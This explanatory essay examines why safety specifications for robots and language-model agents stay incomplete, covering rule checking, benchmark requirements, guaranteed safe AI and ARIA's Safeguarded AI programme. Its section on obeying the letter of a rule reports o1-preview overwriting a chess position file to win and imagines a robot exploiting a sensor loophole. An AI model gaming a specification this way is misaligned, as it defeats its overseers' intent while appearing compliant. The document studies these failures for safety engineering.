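Engineers can look for mistakes in a set of formulas before any robot or agent has to obey them:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and vocabulary | invalid formulas, undefined predicates | a valid formula with the wrong meaning |
| Contradiction | rules that no system could satisfy together | rules that are compatible but wrong |
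| Redundancy | a rule that follows from the others | which of the overlapping rules was the intended one |
| Coverage | a sentence with no formula, or a formula with no source | a wrong formula for the right sentence |
| Faithfulness to the text | wrong numbers, missing conditions | mistakes that the reviewer shares with the translator |
| Example traces | behaviour that the formulas wrongly permit or forbid | anything that the examples don't show |

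FRET's check for contradictions found one in the rules for the dressing robot. The robot had to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately, but it had to use several channels of communication before confirming an incomplete spoken command. It couldn't do both when an incomplete command was also ambiguous. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed dropping the word "immediately" and requiring several channels in both cases, but they don't report whether this removed every conflict. The check also found that many requirements failed at the first step because nobody had described the robot's starting state. It timed out or crashed on some groups of requirements, and it doesn't account for probabilities.

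*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that checks SLEEC rules for five problems: rules that always conflict with others, rules that conflict only in certain situations, redundant rules, rule sets too weak to prevent a stated harm, and rule sets so strict that the system can't do its job. Conflicts that arise only in certain situations are easy to overlook. For example, "wait while a bed is being moved" and "deliver blood within ten minutes" are compatible on most days, but not when a bed is stuck in the only corridor to the operating theatre.

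None of this helps to choose between A, B and C, because each is free of contradictions. If an engineer put all three in one list, a redundancy check would report that B and C follow from A and could be deleted. That is logically correct, but deleting them would leave the hospital with A, which requires a nurse to hold down the button.

Checking faithfulness means comparing the formulas with the original text, and language models did this poorly in two studies. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, as a critic in their main experiments, and it agreed with a human judge on only 13 of 24 cases. When Vaccarino and colleagues asked models to review and rewrite their own translations, the rewrites introduced errors into 11.8% of the correct ones and broke more translations than they fixed. Sonnet's score on Planetarium fell from 79.7% to 70.3%.

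They got better results by replacing the model's opinion with fixed tests, such as whether the file contains as many objects as the text mentions. The model could then change only what a test had flagged, and the program kept a change only if it reduced the number of problems found. This spoiled only 1.3% of the correct translations. But if a translation leaves out a constraint and still runs normally, such tests may not detect the omission. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend using models to help write specifications, but never to decide whether those specifications are right. They also recommend comparing each specification with how the system behaves in practice.

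Example traces let people check a formula without reading it. To compare B with C, a solver can search for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other, and a program can describe that trace in words: "A nurse lets the robot in past one bed. An hour later it goes in past another bed without asking anyone. Is that acceptable?" The nurse's answer eliminates one of the formulas.

The search finds only disagreements between formulas that somebody has already written. All three formulas allow a robot that is already in a narrow corridor to stay there while a bed comes towards it, so comparing them will never produce that trace. The nurse also has to rely on the description. If it mentions a bed, she may assume the rule covers stretchers too, although the hospital's sensors report only beds.

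## Why safety requirements are hard to specify completely

The nurse can only correct rules that somebody has already written. The hospital's rule is about beds, so translating it, checking it or asking about it won't produce a rule about toddlers in the corridor or an oxygen hose across the floor. A set of constraints can be consistent, faithful to its source and correctly enforced, and still leave out much of what people mean by "safe".

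Safety specifications can be incomplete for several reasons. People sometimes leave a requirement unstated or state one that no program can check. A harm can also involve something that the specification's predicates don't describe. And a system that has learned to score well may find behaviour that obeys every rule but defeats the rules' purpose.

### The qualification problem

Researchers met this difficulty long before they tried to constrain neural networks. John McCarthy, who devised the railway-crossing example, called it the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). To cross a river in a rowing boat, for example, people need a boat that doesn't leak, with unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. However long the list gets, someone can think of another condition, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply.

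McCarthy's remedy was to assume that nothing unusual is wrong unless there is some reason to think so. In answer set programming, the idea looks roughly like this:

```
crosses :- boat, not abnormal.
abnormal :- leak.
abnormal :- oars_missing.
```

The program can reach a conclusion without a complete list of exceptions, and adding a new one takes only one more line. This is sensible for planning a river trip, but in a safety rule it brings back the closed-world assumption, because a danger that nobody has listed counts as absent.

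Strong negation solved that problem for the railway crossing, but it doesn't here. With `not abnormal`, the robot ignores any danger that isn't listed. Replacing it with `-abnormal` means the program needs a positive record that nothing at all is wrong, which no sensor can supply, so the robot never moves.

### "Do no harm" as a condition on plans

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to give planning programs a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. They were concerned about software as well as robots. A program told to free up disk space, for example, might delete files that have no backup.

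Their solution was to let people attach conditions to everything a program plans. The condition dont-disturb(C) means that the program must not make C false anywhere that it was true at the start. Let $S_0$ be the state before the plan begins, $S_j$ the state after step $j$, and $\theta$ any way of filling in the variables in $C$. A plan satisfies the condition if

$$S_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; S_j \models C\theta \quad\text{for every } j$$

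If a program must not make a condition C false, and C is "file f exists or has a backup", the program may delete only files that have backups. A second constraint, restore(C), lets the program make C false for a while, as long as C is true again by the end. For example, the program could unpack an archive to read it if it packed the archive again afterward.

This defines "harm" as a list of conditions that a planner can test, but people still have to write the list. The planner was also designed for a world where only its own actions change anything, whereas porters, patients and visitors change things in a hospital all the time. Asimov's law also covers harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni asked when an agent should stop people from harming themselves, but a ban on disturbing things doesn't specify when it should.

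### Requirements that nobody stated

Many recent tests of agents don't include even a list. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety or security of language-model agents that use tools. They sorted the benchmarks by what the agent is told:

| Instructions about safety or security | General-purpose agents | Agents for one domain | Total |
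|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| Only a general goal | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Checkable rules for the agent | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Checkable rules for a single task | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Sixty-one percent of the benchmarks give no requirements, and another 24% give only goals such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe". The designers expect agents to apply common sense.

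Leaving safety requirements to common sense is sometimes reasonable. One benchmark requires an agent to refuse to forge a passport, although nobody has told it that safety matters more than obedience, and few people would disagree. But benchmarks differ in what they treat as common sense. One requires agents always to ask permission before sharing private information, while another requires them to share confidential information where the social setting makes it suitable and to refuse where it doesn't. An agent that always asks first behaves correctly in the first of these two but may fail the second.

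Hong and colleagues considered writing the missing rules themselves, using the expected answers as a guide, but the answers often conflicted. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, the agent must refuse to say whether a lead is qualified "considering recent discussions", because that would breach privacy. In another, it must answer almost the same question about a lead "after assessing recent discussions", so no rule can fit both tasks.

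Developers compare and tune agents on researchers' benchmarks like these, so a requirement missing from the benchmarks gets less attention. Companies may still give the agents they deploy fuller instructions.

### Requirements that no program can check

Hong and colleagues then looked at three benchmarks with explicit rules: the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a voice assistant for cars, and an assistant for medical records. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so they had language models write one, partly from an automated hazard analysis. After they set aside sentences that weren't requirements on the agent, 126 remained.

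For each one, they asked whether ordinary program code could enforce it:

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

For 88 of the 93, simple checks were enough, such as confirming that the customer who wants to cancel a ticket owns it. The other five needed temporal logic or a record of where information came from. Both the proportion and the simplicity of the checks are encouraging, though the medical rules may differ from those a hospital would write.

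The other 33 requirements were of four kinds:

- Style: a medical assistant should stay neutral and not offer medical judgments.
- No invention: the airline's agent should not give information that came from neither the customer nor its tools.
- Procedure: the agent should get the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Common sense: the agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

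Sometimes the logic can express a requirement, but one of the predicates it needs is missing. Temporal logic can easily express the procedural rule that the agent must not ask about the trip until the customer is known, as $\neg ask\_trip\;W\;customer\_known$. But the agent asks in free text, and no simple check can reliably tell whether it has done so, which leaves $ask\_trip$ without a usable definition.

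Engineers can sometimes change the requirement or the system instead. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the booking between agents, so that the agent that asks about the trip can't start until another has finished with the customer's details. For compensation, a program could block the payment tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". The program can enforce this rule perfectly, but it would also block payment to a customer who writes "What will you pay me for the delay?"

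Some of the enforceable rules also needed knowledge that the researchers didn't have. They left out ten of the 34 medical rules because only an expert could fill in the details, such as the right unit of dosage for each drug.

They tested agents with and without the checks they had built:

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
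|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The checks didn't make any of the agents less useful. The gains for the car and medical assistants were statistically significant. Those for the airline's agents weren't, but there were only 50 airline tasks. Without checks, the medical assistant broke a rule in 62% of tasks when simulated users tried to trick it into breaking one.

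With the checks on, violations of the rules they can enforce fell to zero by design. Nobody measured compliance with the other 33 requirements, so an airline agent with no recorded violations could still have invented a refund policy.

### Harms outside the vocabulary

A rule can be explicit, checkable and enforced, and still miss the harm it was meant to prevent. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) describes a car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians, cyclists and stationary obstacles. A pedestrian jumps out of the car's way, so the distance never falls below two metres and the car records no problem.

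Suppose a rule requires a car to stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, and the car comes within 2.5 metres of a pedestrian who stops walking. In signal temporal logic, the robustness is 0.5, meaning the car satisfied the rule with half a metre to spare. If the pedestrian had kept walking, the car would have hit them, and the robustness would have been −2. Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss. The rule can't detect it because it is defined only over distances that actually occurred.

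Judea Pearl's theory of causation offers a way to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had acted differently. The program infers the situation from the recording, changes the pedestrian's decision, and calculates the consequences. This requires a model of how the pedestrian would have moved, and someone has to choose which alternative decision to test. If the program assumes that every pedestrian stands still, it will report near misses with people who finished crossing in plenty of time, whereas it will find none if it assumes that they all jump out of the way.

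An ordinary monitor can't check for such near misses because one of the two runs never happened, as with the bank's rule about falling incomes.

Dietterich wants organisations to count near misses and other anomalies because they can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. The hospital could likewise count how often staff press themselves against the wall as the robot passes. If this happens regularly, the robot's distance rule needs review, even if the robot has never broken it.

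In ROAD-R, the predicates existed, but the team dropped some rules because of labelling errors in the data. Those rules may be true of real roads, but a model can break them in every frame without anyone counting a violation.

### Obeying the letter of a rule

The pedestrian's jump exposed a loophole in the car's rule by accident. An optimising system can search for such loopholes, or at least keep using the ones it comes across. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system achieves the stated objective without producing the result people wanted.

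In early 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, published *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. Palisade told language models to win against a powerful chess engine, which they played by typing commands on the computer that stored the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes overwrote the file that held the position to give itself a winning one, and the engine resigned. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried such tricks only after a hint that normal play wouldn't work.

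The instruction was to win, and the program recorded a win. A rule against editing that file would not prevent other workarounds, such as starting a second copy of the engine and playing its moves.

Safety rules have the same weakness. Suppose the hospital's sensors register a bed as moving only when its speed is above zero. The robot stops in the doorway of corridor b, so a porter pushing a bed the other way has to stop too. The bed's speed falls to zero, *moving(b)* becomes false, and the robot enters the corridor and squeezes past without breaking the rule at any step. If this happens by chance during training, a learner rewarded for fast deliveries may well repeat it.

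Rare loopholes matter much more when something is searching for them. Say one plan in 10,000 exploits a gap in the rules. A robot that picked a plan at random would almost never hit on one. But if a planner compares 100,000 independent plans, the chance that at least one of them exploits the gap is

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{100{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-10} \approx 99.995\%$$

If such plans also save time, the planner will tend to choose them.

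Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem as Goodhart's law in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgments well in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises for it. A specification may therefore have to be extremely accurate if the system it constrains is good at planning. They also want specifications that can be satisfied completely, so that the system gains nothing by optimising further.

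Dietterich points out that ordinary engineering has a milder form of the problem. Designers who optimise for cost, weight or power end up with designs near the limit of what is feasible. These designs withstand the hazards the designers knew about but are vulnerable to new ones.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Despite these difficulties, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI systems should come with mathematical guarantees. They propose extending the usual verification scheme to whole AI systems, with a world model that describes how a system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier could return a bound on the probability of a violation instead of a proof.

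One argument for modelling AI systems and proving them safe is that testing can't justify enough confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Proponents compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for modelling but a weaker one for proof, since bridge engineers estimate loads and add margins rather than prove that a bridge can never fall.

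Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | people judge the system by intuition |
| 2 | written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI system |
| 3 | written by hand, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | written in logic, with neural networks supplying some of the predicates |
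| 5 | assembled from parts that AI writes and people check |
| 6 | written by hand, for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise |
| 7 | everything that people might want, in every context |

The bed rule is at level 3 if maps and transport records supply its predicates, and at level 4 if a camera network does.

Some safety requirements are very difficult to specify completely. For example, a chatbot might be required never to give harmful advice, but whether advice is harmful depends on what the user does with it and on many facts about the world. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about whether someone has been harmed in borderline cases.

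Sceptics focus on the world model, because a proof is only as reliable as the models it uses. Engineers can prove that a Mars lander's software has no internal bugs, but that doesn't prove that the lander will land safely. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, they would need to predict its effects on a human body, which is far beyond current biology. They would also need detailed measurements of that body. Even with a valid proof, a buyer couldn't easily tell whether it applies to the machine in front of them.

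Safety requirements are also hard to specify completely even when everything is software. A programmer can prove that a program never reads past the end of its own memory. It is much harder to state, let alone prove, that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server through a series of innocent-looking requests, because the statement would have to cover every way a program can affect other systems.

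Supporters reply that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. Supporters also have more limited aims than the critics suggest, such as protecting cryptographic keys from extraction by a specified class of attackers. People could then use designs from an untrusted AI, as long as each came with a proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This bound weakens quickly. If $\epsilon$ is one in 100,000 and the system takes ten steps per second, the bound is about 70% after an hour and 6% after eight hours.

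They also reply, less convincingly, that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough. But a system needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover everything the system might do.

Much of the disagreement depends on the requirement in question. Dalrymple and colleagues' list of achievable projects includes a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Engineers can specify that requirement by listing the pathogens. The sceptics are right that engineers can't fully specify a synthesiser that can't make anything harmful. Supporters were also right about the cost of proofs, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries showed, but people still have to choose what to prove.

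### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

David Dalrymple later launched a programme to put these ideas into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the £59 million programme, which has since changed course twice.

ARIA originally planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in critical industries, to build support for a rule that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025, it cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that training went to tools for modelling and verification.

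ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It is now putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Existing projects on physical systems continue, including one on medicine supply chains. Dalrymple has become an adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to finish at the end of 2027.

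ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to any failure to specify physical safety. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later goals, but the programme has moved to the area where specifications are easiest to write, since software is much easier to model than a hospital.

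Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to inspect carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that reveal edge cases and hidden assumptions. A proof cannot determine which risks are acceptable, so the programme is also looking for fair ways to combine different people's views on that question.

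### Permitting only what is listed

Nobody can list every danger, but people can often list what a system needs to do. If the specification forbids everything else, forgetting a needed action makes the system less useful rather than less safe. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related idea, the conservative specification, which is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. The loss of usefulness can be large, as it was for LeanGuard's agents when they could read data but not change it.

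Listing permitted actions doesn't remove the qualification problem either. The rule "The robot may enter a corridor with no bed in it" needs further conditions, such as a dry floor and no fire alarm. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination, which is why FORGE needed a rule about emails that depend on both untrusted input and sensitive data.

### Narrowing the domain

Requirements are easier to list for a system that does only one job. Hong and colleagues found checkable rules for the agent as a whole in only five benchmarks, and each covers a single domain. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules. An airline's agent that can use only the airline's booking tools can cause harm in a limited number of ways.

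Safety engineers have long begun by defining a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it will work, such as motorway driving for lorries. They then divide the domain into scenarios and analyse the hazards in each one. Dietterich notes that general-purpose AI has no such domain, except in narrow applications, and that frequent changes in the technology alter what it can do and what harm it can cause.

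Limiting a system to a narrow domain also offers no protection once the system leaves that domain. A hospital robot, for example, may roll out into the car park because someone left a lift door open. A monitor can watch for unfamiliar conditions, but according to Dietterich no method is guaranteed to detect everything new. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on its best guess as a fact. Another part of the system must then be able to handle an unknown object.

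For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two specifications. The full one applies in the scenarios the designers anticipated. In other scenarios, a backup system maintains a smaller set of core rules and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

### Falling back to a safe state

Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement with three parts. A learned controller runs the system, a monitor watches the controller, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if something goes wrong. Engineers don't have to specify everything the learned controller should do, as long as the monitor reacts in time and the backup can always reach a safe state.

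Stopping can be dangerous, even though it is the safe state for many machines. It was dangerous when the simulated robot stopped in the path of a stretcher. A car stopped on a railway crossing is also in danger, but it satisfies the emergency-brake rule described earlier because that rule applies only while the car is moving.

Software agents can't always stop safely either. To change a passenger's flight, an agent may have to cancel the old booking before it makes a new one. If a monitor halts it between the two steps, the passenger has no flight. Soteria tries to prevent this by checking the whole plan before the first step.

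A system can cause harm by failing to do its task. For example, a robot carrying blood to an operating theatre breaks no rule about corridors if it parks, but the delay could harm the patient. Whether stopping is safe can therefore depend on requirements that nobody wrote down.

The same problem affects specifications that use inaction as a baseline. One of Ammann's example specifications limits the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. If half of all patients would die without a delivery, a robot that reduces the death rate to 40% compares well with doing nothing, even if a better robot could reduce it to 1%.

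### Judgment where instructions run out

AI companies respond to missing rules differently, by training models to work out what people would want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, revises the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants them to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

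OpenAI's Model Spec now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style but kept firm safety boundaries and a chain of command, which determines whose instructions apply when they conflict.

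The "spec" here is a document in ordinary language that a neural network interprets, which corresponds to level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. It isn't a formal specification, and a solver can't decide whether a reply shows enough care.

A model with good judgment could handle cases that a formula misses, without anyone adding a new predicate. It might recognise that a pedestrian leaping out of the way means the car was driving badly, that overwriting the chess position isn't winning, or that a toddler in a corridor matters as much as a bed. But nobody can prove that the model will recognise the next such case, and specification gaming shows that capable models sometimes follow the literal wording of an instruction and miss its intent.

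OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet its new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. The company is exploring new ways to train them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, argues that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Companies have little outside help in writing such specifications. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, offer some guidance and identify eight open problems.

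People also disagree about how much judgment an agent should use. One benchmark that Hong and colleagues reviewed treats an agent as unsafe if it follows instructions too rigidly and ignores what the user probably meant. Hong and colleagues dispute this, because for an agent that updates medical records, following the explicit instruction may be better than guessing the intention behind it. They would use programs to enforce every important requirement that can be made precise, and a second model to watch for violations of the rest.
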